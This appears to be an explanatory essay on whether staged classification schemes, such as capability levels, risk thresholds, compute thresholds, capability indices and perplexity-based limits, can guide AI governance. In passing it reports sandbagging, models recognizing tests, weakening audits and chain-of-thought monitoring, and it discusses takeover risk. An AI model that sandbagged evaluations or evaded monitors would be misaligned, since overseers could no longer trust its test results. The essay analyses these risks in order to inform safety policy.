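# Is AI progress predictable enough for staged classification schemes to guide governance?

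## What staged classification schemes are and what they assume

A staged classification scheme sorts AI systems, or the companies that develop them, into ordered stages. The stage determines what the developer has to do, or what other people should expect from the system. Developers, researchers and lawmakers have all written such schemes, and they call the stages levels, tiers or thresholds.

Stages appeal to planners because they allow decisions in advance. A government cannot negotiate new rules for every model, but it can decide beforehand what should happen once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. This works only if AI progress is regular enough, or at least visible enough, for a scheme written today to be sound for next year's systems.

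OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, ties a duty to a stage of cybersecurity ability. It classes a model as Critical if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Once a model reaches that stage, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model it had placed in the Critical stage.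 It also judged its new safeguards good enough for release, with the most advanced cyber abilities open only to a small group of testers at first.

OpenAI had published the first version of the framework in December 2023, well before any of its models came near these abilities. The company was therefore applying a definition of the Critical stage that it had written before anyone could examine the model.

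### How developers build and test models

Most current schemes are mainly about large language models, which developers build in two broad phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as repairing a program, and the training procedure strengthens behavior that scores well. Both phases count toward training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to make the model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. People write the totals as powers of ten, so a model trained with 10^26 FLOP used ten times the compute of one trained with 10^25. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models.

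Once a model is finished, developers run evaluations to test its abilities or tendencies. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare models. Benchmarks become less useful over time, as OpenAI found with Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that material from the test had leaked into Astra's training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it discovered new flaws and chained them into working attacks. The Critical classification was a judgment based on all of this evidence rather than a score.

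### Ladders that describe progress

Staged schemes fall into three families, according to whether they rank progress, danger or inputs. Those that rank progress draw heavily on the car industry. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car drives itself everywhere. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) credit these levels with making clear discussion of policy and progress possible, and they wanted the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI). METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, says in its briefing *AGI* that the term commonly means a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human abilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks.

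Morris and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind, began with nine existing formulations of AGI or related ideas, from Alan Turing's imitation game to the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". From these they drew six principles:

- A definition should concern what a system can do and not how it does it, so consciousness and brain-like design drop out.
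- It should count both performance (how well a system does a task) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it covers).
- It should cover cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, without requiring a robot body.
- It should ask what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, because deployment also depends on law and social acceptance.
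- The tests should resemble work that people value in real life, even where such work is awkward to score.
- The definition should mark out a path to AGI, with points along the way, and not a single endpoint.

The result is a grid with performance on one side and generality on the other.

| Level | Performance | Examples among narrow systems | General systems, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Human workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
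| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

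A general system is assigned a level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. Its performance on each task is compared with that of adults who have the relevant skill, so the standard for English prose is fluent, literate adults. In September 2023 the leading chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues placed them at Emerging. They recommended that each model's documentation describe this mix of levels in full. Their 2025 revision renamed Level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", but kept the 2023 placements, which are now badly out of date. By September 2026 OpenAI was announcing an AGI era, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

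Morris and colleagues use separate scales for how capable a system is and how much autonomy people give it. At Autonomy Level 0, a human does everything. At Levels 1 to 4, the AI serves in turn as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert that leads the work, and at Level 5 it acts as a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes higher levels possible but not compulsory. For example, a driving instructor may want a car with no automation however good self-driving software becomes. The risks also depend on the AI's role. Users may form one-sided emotional attachments to a chatbot that acts as a collaborator, whereas a fully autonomous agent raises the risk of misalignment, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A regulator who knows only a model's capability level therefore lacks much of the information needed to judge its risks.

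OpenAI's own ladder became public in July 2024 through press reports about an internal document. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) listed its five levels:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, with human-level problem-solving.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention.
5. Organizations, meaning AI that can do the work of an organization.

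OpenAI executives and other senior leaders drew up the scale, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore. They defined agents as systems that could spend several days acting on a user's behalf. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI, the company's founding mission, fell on the scale. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected, in *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, that the upper levels already describe superintelligence rather than human-level AI. The objection has merit because no single human can do the work of a whole organization.

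### Ladders that rank dangers

To trigger precautions, risk ladders list abilities that could lead to very severe harm and the protection each one calls for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that such capability thresholds are common in company safety policies. METR also found conditions for halting development in eight companies' policies.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced its AI Safety Levels in September 2023, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company matched levels of capability with required protections and promised to pause if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the levels describe only the protections around existing models. For future capabilities, the policy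 now centers on strong arguments for safety, because Anthropic came to regard fixed lists of controls as too rigid.

OpenAI uses two stages, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development.

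Google DeepMind's equivalent is the Critical Capability Level. Google DeepMind (2025) reserves the term for threats that warrant its most rigorous governance and mitigation, and applies some safety measures before a model reaches such a level. In April 2026 the company added another kind of stage, the Tracked Capability Level, in certain domains.

These policies are voluntary, but according to GovAI, they served as a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

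### Ladders that count inputs

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, and lawmakers in several jurisdictions have adopted one. Developers can estimate the compute for a training run before they start it. This gives regulators an easy way to identify which companies deserve attention before anybody has tested a model, and to leave smaller developers alone. Training compute is a proxy for abilities that are harder to observe, and does not directly measure danger.

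Governments have tried something similar with computer hardware. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it first defined as machines capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so quickly that officials had to update the figure six times within a decade, according to the literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, but the controls still became less and less effective at keeping computing power from American adversaries. Officials could easily measure a computer's speed, but a speed that was exceptional one year was ordinary soon afterwards.

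### Why a description is not yet a rule

People define AI for at least three purposes, according to the same review: to build it, to study its effects on society, and to regulate it. A definition that serves researchers well can fail as law, because a regulator can't attach duties to a class of systems unless somebody can determine which systems belong to it. Morris and colleagues deliberately leave that open. They propose no benchmark, and they don't settle which tasks count toward generality or whether some should be mandatory. They hesitate to name the share of tasks a system must pass, suggesting only that it will be very high but probably below 100%. They also want testers to keep adding new tasks. This matters little to researchers, who can use a shared vocabulary even if its terms are imprecise, but a company that faces a fine or a halt in development needs to know whether the rules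 cover its model.

A rule also needs a stated duty and someone with the authority to apply it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has both. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Applying the framework still requires interpretation, because reasonable experts could disagree about how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "hardened" system must be.

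Staged schemes also assume that their categories will keep their meaning. Legal categories are usually proxies for some underlying concern, and technical change can make a category stop matching that concern, as it did with the export controls. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification". The risk is greatest early in a technology's development, when nobody fully understands its effects, yet a poor definition is hard to replace once enacted.

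### The four assumptions

A scheme may assume that stages arrive in a known order, that people can roughly predict when they will arrive, that someone can measure their arrival, and that there is time to respond. Most schemes rely on some of these assumptions more than others.

| Assumption | Ladders of progress | Ladders of danger | Ladders of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known order | Strong, especially where levels differ in kind | Needed only within each danger | Trivial for the numbers themselves |
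| Foreseeable timing | Needed for planning, not for description | Needed to schedule tests and prepare safeguards | Strong, because a fixed number ages |
| Measurable arrival | Strong, though the tests are often missing | Strong | Easy for compute, uncertain for the abilities it represents |
| Time to respond | Irrelevant until someone attaches a duty | Strong | Needed to revise the threshold as well as to act on it |

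The assumption that stages arrive in order matters most for a scheme like OpenAI's five levels. The percentile levels of Morris and colleagues cannot arrive out of sequence on any one task, because a system that outperforms 90% of skilled adults also outperforms half of them. OpenAI's sequence, in which AI acts reliably for days on a user's behalf before it contributes to an invention, is a prediction about technology with no comparable guarantee. Percentiles do not remove the problem altogether, because a general system can advance quickly in one field and slowly in another. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning, which they consider a potentially dangerous combination.

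Risk ladders can avoid much of this difficulty by treating each danger separately. Anthropic moved in that direction in March 2025, when it dropped the idea of defining tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one. It explained in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be close to one threshold in biology and far from another in AI research, and a single number for the whole model would hide the difference.

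Technical details can contain unstated assumptions about timing. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer, a margin of further scaling between the model under test and the next threshold. Setting such a margin requires predicting roughly how much ability a given increase in scale will bring. In the version history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind, and in October 2024 it replaced the fixed buffer with a more general requirement. Compute thresholds require a longer-range forecast, since the lawmakers who choose a number are guessing which models will deserve scrutiny until the law is amended. Some advocates of risk ladders hope to avoid forecasts by using if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specified measure if a model turns out to have a specified capability. These commitments rely instead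 on measuring the capability and carrying out the response.

OpenAI tracks a danger with formal thresholds only if it can build or adopt evaluations that closely follow the potential for harm. It puts some abilities that it cannot yet measure rigorously on a separate research list. One of these is sandbagging, a model's ability and tendency to perform differently in tests than in real use. This approach is sensible, but it means that a serious risk may have no threshold because nobody knows how to test for it. Measurement can also become harder as models approach a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

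Even a reliable test is of little use without enough lead time, the interval between a warning that a stage is near and the moment a model reaches it. OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and classed Astra as Critical on September 1, less than seven months later. The first public warning about Astra came 25 days before that classification. Between the warning and the classification, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. OpenAI could tighten its controls within days and delay its own release, but a legislature has no such control over the pace of development and may need years to amend a statute. Morris and colleagues similarly worry that if AI moves between levels faster than governments can negotiate, the change may itself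 destabilize relations between them.

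## The case that progress is regular enough to plan by stages

OpenAI classed Astra as Critical 25 days after its first public warning about the model. Some researchers and company leaders conclude from such short intervals that a warning issued only once a model exists comes too late for safeguards that take months or years to build. They would therefore decide in advance which duties apply at given points on a trend that is already visible.

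The argument has four steps:

1. The inputs to AI development grow steadily, and investment fixes much of that growth years ahead. A company that wants more computing power must order chips, secure electricity and build data centers long before it can train a model with them.
2. Measures that average over many tasks move smoothly, even when single abilities jump. A new model may suddenly pass a test that its predecessor failed, but one such jump barely moves an average over dozens of tests.
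3. Strong safeguards take a long time to build. Protecting a model against theft by a foreign state, training outside auditors and passing a law all take longer than the few weeks of warning that a finished model provides.
4. Companies and governments should therefore agree on duties before a stage arrives, and tie them to levels on the trend.

The general case for trusting trends is that extrapolation has a good record. In a reader discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one participant made this argument, citing Moore's law (the steady doubling of components on a chip), US economic output and the spread of solar panels. The participant added that someone with no special knowledge might consider progress equally likely to be slower than the trend, on it, or faster. A trend-based forecast would then have about a two in three chance of being reached on time, and anyone who expects a slowdown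 would need to give a reason. The argument is a reasonable starting point, but people remember Moore's law partly because it lasted, and it could not be used to predict which products the chips would make possible.

The claim about inputs is strongest for hardware. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also counts research labor as an input, whether it comes from humans or AI systems. Investors can't fix the supply of automated labor years ahead, as they can with hardware, because it depends on how good the next models turn out to be.

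### One scale from many benchmarks

Defining stages as levels on a trend requires a scale that outlasts any single test. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to the research organization Epoch AI, after which leading models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. The leading candidate for a longer-lasting scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into a single number for each model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index can compare models that never took the same test.

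Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It resembles item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Suppose one model has taken tests A and B, and another has taken B and C. Their scores on B link all three tests, so a statistician can estimate which test is hardest and which model is strongest. The index does this for many models and benchmarks at once. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

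score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise beyond that point. For example, a model ten points above the benchmark's difficulty should score about 73% if the slope is 0.1 and about 95% if it is 0.3. The fitting procedure finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the recorded scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

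Progress at the frontier has been very regular on this scale. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI found that the highest score has since risen in a straight line by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in this way. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 that September. Two years at 14 points a year would give roughly 165, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 169. A line drawn through o1-mini at that rate would have predicted Astra's score about four months late. Few AI forecasts have come so close, though this is a crude check on one model.

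One weakness of the index as a basis for rules is that it becomes less certain at the frontier, where regulators would most need it. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the index. One benchmark score gave an estimate of 161.6, plus or minus 0.75. A hypothetical score of 95% for GPT-6 gave 176, with a wider margin of plus or minus 4 because the benchmark barely distinguishes between models that strong. Developers can also use different scales. Anthropic has an internal version with many private benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. A law that named a score would therefore have to specify whose index it meant. A single number for general capability also brings back the difficulty that led Anthropic to stop grouping its thresholds into levels.

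### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

A second candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as a shared measure on November 22, 2026. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, which is training a system to compress, or equivalently to predict, a very large body of data. On this view, the pace of progress in compression is "key to understanding the arc of advances in AI".

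Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The evaluator takes a text that the model has not seen before and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, so a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called "log-perplexity". A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

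OpenAI measures log-perplexity on a dataset of its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 over that range. These small differences in prediction accompanied very large differences in what the models could do.

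Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68, and OpenAI may be close to that range. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures, gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model from November. Another improvement of the same size would bring OpenAI to 0.703, at the edge of the range.

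The proposed response is a set of "common limits". Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, reproduces the central passage, from which the main terms are clear:

- The developers would set the limits themselves, as an industry standard, and each would commit to respecting them. Pachocki does not propose a regulator.
- They would measure perplexity together with other, unspecified quantities that they can track across companies.
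- A limit would lift when the ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behavior.
- The standard would begin with one limit and the conditions for going beyond it. Further limits would follow.

Pachocki also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the coming range, and how to challenge the safety arguments for them, by the time anyone first uses such models. This is urgent because Pachocki expects that, as loss falls, current methods of auditing a model's behavior will degrade further and models will get better at recognizing tests. Capability thresholds depend on those tests, whereas a limit on loss would take effect even if nobody had thought to test for the ability that made the next model dangerous.

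The proposal drew quick support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 by publishing his company's own loss trend. He accepts loss as a research tool but objects to using it as the basis for a limit (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026).

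The proposal is not yet a complete rule. Pachocki does not specify the first limit or the test that would show monitoring had improved enough, and several OpenAI employees said soon after publication that the post was not meant as a specific proposal. Loss is also hard to compare between developers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers the loss without making the model any better. Developers could correct for this by using a common unit of text, but they would need to agree on the correction and on a shared test set. Neither looks like a fundamental obstacle. The missing test for monitoring is more serious, because without it a limit would either become an indefinite halt or be open to negotiation after a developer had reached it.

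### The AI Futures proposals

Pachocki's limits are part of a wider debate about "pacing", a term that spread in 2026 after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing from a pause. Pacing means speeding development up when security and institutions can cope and slowing it down when they can't. Leicht also complains that nobody has settled how to do it.

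Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offered a more exact definition in August. For them, pacing means moderating the time at which developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. The authors, who also belong to the AI Futures Project, describe four options for the United States:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers. Lifland and colleagues see this as a stopgap.
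2. Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would publish the code and results of the safety work, so that they could not easily use it to advance capabilities in secret. The government would measure capabilities with something like the ECI and adjust the shares.
3. A cap on the capability of the models that companies may use to automate AI research. The suggested version is a delay: a company could use a model for this purpose only about nine months after training finished.
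4. A maximum level of risk, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors judging whether each company stays below it.

They would generally start with the simplest measure and work toward the harder ones, choosing either the minimum shares or the cap on research models. They regard the risk limit as ideal because it would reward a company for using safer methods and allow faster progress where the safety case was strong, but it depends heavily on subjective judgment. The example limit is also less strict than it sounds, since a constant 1% monthly risk compounds to about 11% over a year.

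Some of these options require more confidence in trends than others. Adjusting compute shares by capability score requires a reliable index, while a nine-month delay applies whatever the model can do and requires only a record of when training ended. Lifland and colleagues believe that the US government could already require pacing with little setup time, but that preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. Their view supports preparing early, but weakens any claim that governments must forecast a stage years ahead before they can act.

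Minimum shares also require deciding who gives up the computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modeled a regulator that tries to minimize the risk of catastrophe while limiting both the loss to customers and the delay to each capability milestone. In the baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety research early cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more optimistic starting assumption. Taking compute from capability research as well improved the result by at most one percentage point. These figures depend on assumptions about how fast safety research produces results, which nobody has measured. Still, the model shows how much planning is possible if capabilities arrive as milestones on a schedule.

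By November the AI Futures Project had moved toward rules that do not depend on reaching a stage. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) separates conditional pacing, which begins when a model meets a condition such as a capability threshold, from unconditional pacing, such as a fixed cap on research compute. Lifland warns against merely delaying training runs, because researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay. This "software overhang" could produce a sudden burst of progress when training resumed. The objection also applies to Pachocki's limits, since a company waiting at one limit could keep improving its methods and then pass several later limits in one run.

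Larsen and Dean therefore propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, that independent auditors verify the disclosures, and that companies then cap the share going to capabilities research. In their illustration, that share falls from 64% to about 20%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put more durable policies in place. On December 1, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) went further, calling for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible and then an effort to reach an international agreement.

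Lifland was replying to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) instead calls for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little or no human input. Anthropic also announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, 机器之心 reports. This is pacing on a very small scale, and it shows a developer treating safeguards as work that needs time.

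### A duty tied to a point on the trend

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that companies commit in advance to devoting a quarter of their computing power to safety before any model reaches 205 on the ECI, and more at higher scores. The 25% figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of capital costs at the low end. The 205 threshold is just below 210, the score at which the AI Futures Project's model places AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks.

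If the ECI frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year from Astra's 169, it will reach 205 in the spring of 2029 and 210 about four months later. Companies would have two and a half years to prepare, which is an advantage over 25 days. If progress ran twice as fast, the frontier would reach 205 around the end of 2027 and 210 only two months later. The duty would still apply at the right level of capability, but companies that had planned for 2029 would not be ready for it.

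Score is linked much less closely to danger than to date. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points, because 5 points once corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. By that rule, a model at 205 would be almost 150 times as dangerous as Astra. ptd admits that the assumption is heavily simplified and inaccurate. The proposal can work without it, since its main purpose is to set a precedent for specific commitments, but without the assumption, the choice of 205 over 190 or 220 rests mostly on one group's model.

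### What the view concedes and what would refute it

Supporters of planning by trends do not claim to know exact dates, and they claim even less knowledge of individual abilities. Pachocki writes of the next range of loss, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, was harsher in a response quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

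This concession weakens the case for general precautions less than the case for specific ones. Better security for model weights and better monitoring are useful whichever ability develops next, so a company can start on them without knowing whether that will be biology or hacking. But it cannot use a loss of 0.70 to design a filter for dangerous biology questions or decide which outside experts should test a model. Companies can therefore use a trend to schedule general preparation, but a scheme that ties a particular safeguard to a particular danger needs other information.

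A lasting break in the trends would count more heavily against the view, and the record already shows sharp changes in pace. Two years of progress added 28 points on the ECI at the rate that followed the first reasoning models, but would have added 12 at the rate for models that do not reason. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, loss at OpenAI barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply during 2026. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, suspects that the shape of the loss curve is partly an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used little test data.

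A scheme that ties duties to capability levels can still work if the rate of progress changes, because planners can redraw the trend line and keep the levels. It fails if the new rate leaves less time than the safeguards need, or if planners notice the change too late. Detecting a change takes time because individual scores are imprecise. The 90% confidence interval for o1-mini's ECI score, for example, spans about 5 points, or four months of progress at the recent rate. Ho and colleagues designed their method partly to detect sudden accelerations, which many people expect if AI takes over AI research. They tested it on a simple case with a single turning point, and Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual and may need different methods.

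The view would also fail if the trends remained smooth but stopped tracking danger. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat from 2023 to late 2025 while its models improved greatly through later stages of training, so a limit on loss alone would have missed almost all of that progress. Turning a measure into a limit could weaken its connection to danger further, because developers could learn to stay below the limit while their models become more dangerous. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argued that a developer could easily worsen a model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities the developer cares about. Lifland and colleagues would include private benchmarks in any official index for a similar reason.

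## The case that stages need detection, not prediction

A developer can also tie a duty to a dangerous capability rather than to a date. It then doesn't need to predict when its models will be able to help a novice make a biological weapon, as long as it notices in time and has already decided how to respond. Karnofsky (2024) gives the general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs more time to prepare them.

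Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, had worked on the idea with METR the year before. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked developers to state which dangerous capabilities would exceed their current protections, what those protections are, and how they would detect early warning signs. It also asked whether they were prepared to pause, and how outsiders could check that they had kept their commitments.

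If-then commitments have a political advantage because they set no date. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a year and someone who expects it in thirty can support the same commitment. The first expects it to bring strong safeguards soon, and the second expects it to require little more than regular testing. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, write that if-then commitments "partially escape" the reliance on prediction because they specify who acts and how, but not when. They still rely partly on prediction because tests and safeguards take time, and models may keep improving in the meantime.

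### From a threat model to a decision

Karnofsky works through an example that begins with a threat model, which is an account of how an AI model could lead to harm. In this one, a novice wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. Few people have the expertise to build such a weapon, and even fewer of them would want to. One estimate given to the US Congress was that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus with a published genome. A model that could act as an expert adviser, answering questions and looking at photographs of work in progress, would offer that expertise to every user.

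Researchers can check part of this account before any such model exists. Karnofsky suggests having two groups of novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks, one with access to a human expert by chat and one without. If the expert makes little difference, an AI adviser of the same quality probably wouldn't either, and the threat model needs revision.

The next step is to define a capability threshold for the threat. Karnofsky imagines an attacker with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

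AI companies have settled on similar wording for their biological risk thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the policies of the industry body's members, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under nearly all of these policies, the test is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. But nobody has defined "significantly", and the companies use different baselines. In May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Amazon with whatever else was publicly available. A fixed baseline year makes it easier to see how much the danger has grown in total. If the baseline moves, each model may look like a small step beyond the last, even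 after many such steps have made weapons much easier to build.

Testing the threshold directly would mean giving novices a model and seeing whether they could make a weapon, which is unacceptable. Even a trial with harmless organisms is expensive and slow. Developers therefore start with easier tasks, such as questions about biology and laboratory work. If a model does badly on these, it is unlikely to be a good adviser, and the developer can stop there. The developer needs better evidence if the model does well, because it may still be unable to guide a novice through practical work. A template that METR wrote for companies behind the frontier takes this approach, starting with low-cost evaluations and "pre-hazard" thresholds before the hazardous ones.

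Simple tests can underestimate a model's abilities if testers give it weak prompts or too few tools, or overestimate them if it memorized similar questions during training. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence and paying attention to the steps that usually stop an attacker, such as acquiring materials and troubleshooting a procedure. METR worried from the start that people might not find tests that gave reliable early warnings without constant false alarms.

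Karnofsky's commitment requires two safeguards once a model reaches the threshold. Even a determined user must be reliably unable to get the dangerous advice, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The first safeguard depends on the second, because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives more concrete requirements. Developers would verify the identity of anyone using advanced biology features, filter both questions and answers, and show that thousands of hours of attempted attacks had produced no general way around the protections. They also would not release the weights publicly. METR notes that even these measures may not be enough.

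The decision depends on which safeguard is missing. Under METR's 2023 proposal, a developer that can't prevent misuse must not deploy the model, even inside the company. A developer that can't protect the model's weights must secure them as well as it can and stop developing more models with the same abilities until its security improves.

Even when safeguards are ready, someone must judge whether they are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) therefore describes two thresholds in sequence, one for the dangerous ability and another for the risk that remains after the developer adds safeguards. Developers can compare the remaining risk with a fixed standard or with the risk that other companies' models already pose. The second method keeps a careful company from falling behind, but can lead to "risk creep", in which each company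 accepts slightly more danger because the others have. Karnofsky and METR would also let a developer continue without adequate safeguards if a less careful rival is close behind or ahead, but under METR's version the developer must say openly that its work is no longer safe.

### Why some forecasting returns

The warning has to come before the model reaches the dangerous ability. The gap between the two is the safety margin, and its size depends on how often the developer tests the model. Anthropic's first policy, which Karnofsky quotes, called for a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and a margin of about sixfold. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so a technique that gets the same result with half the operations doubles a training run's effective compute.

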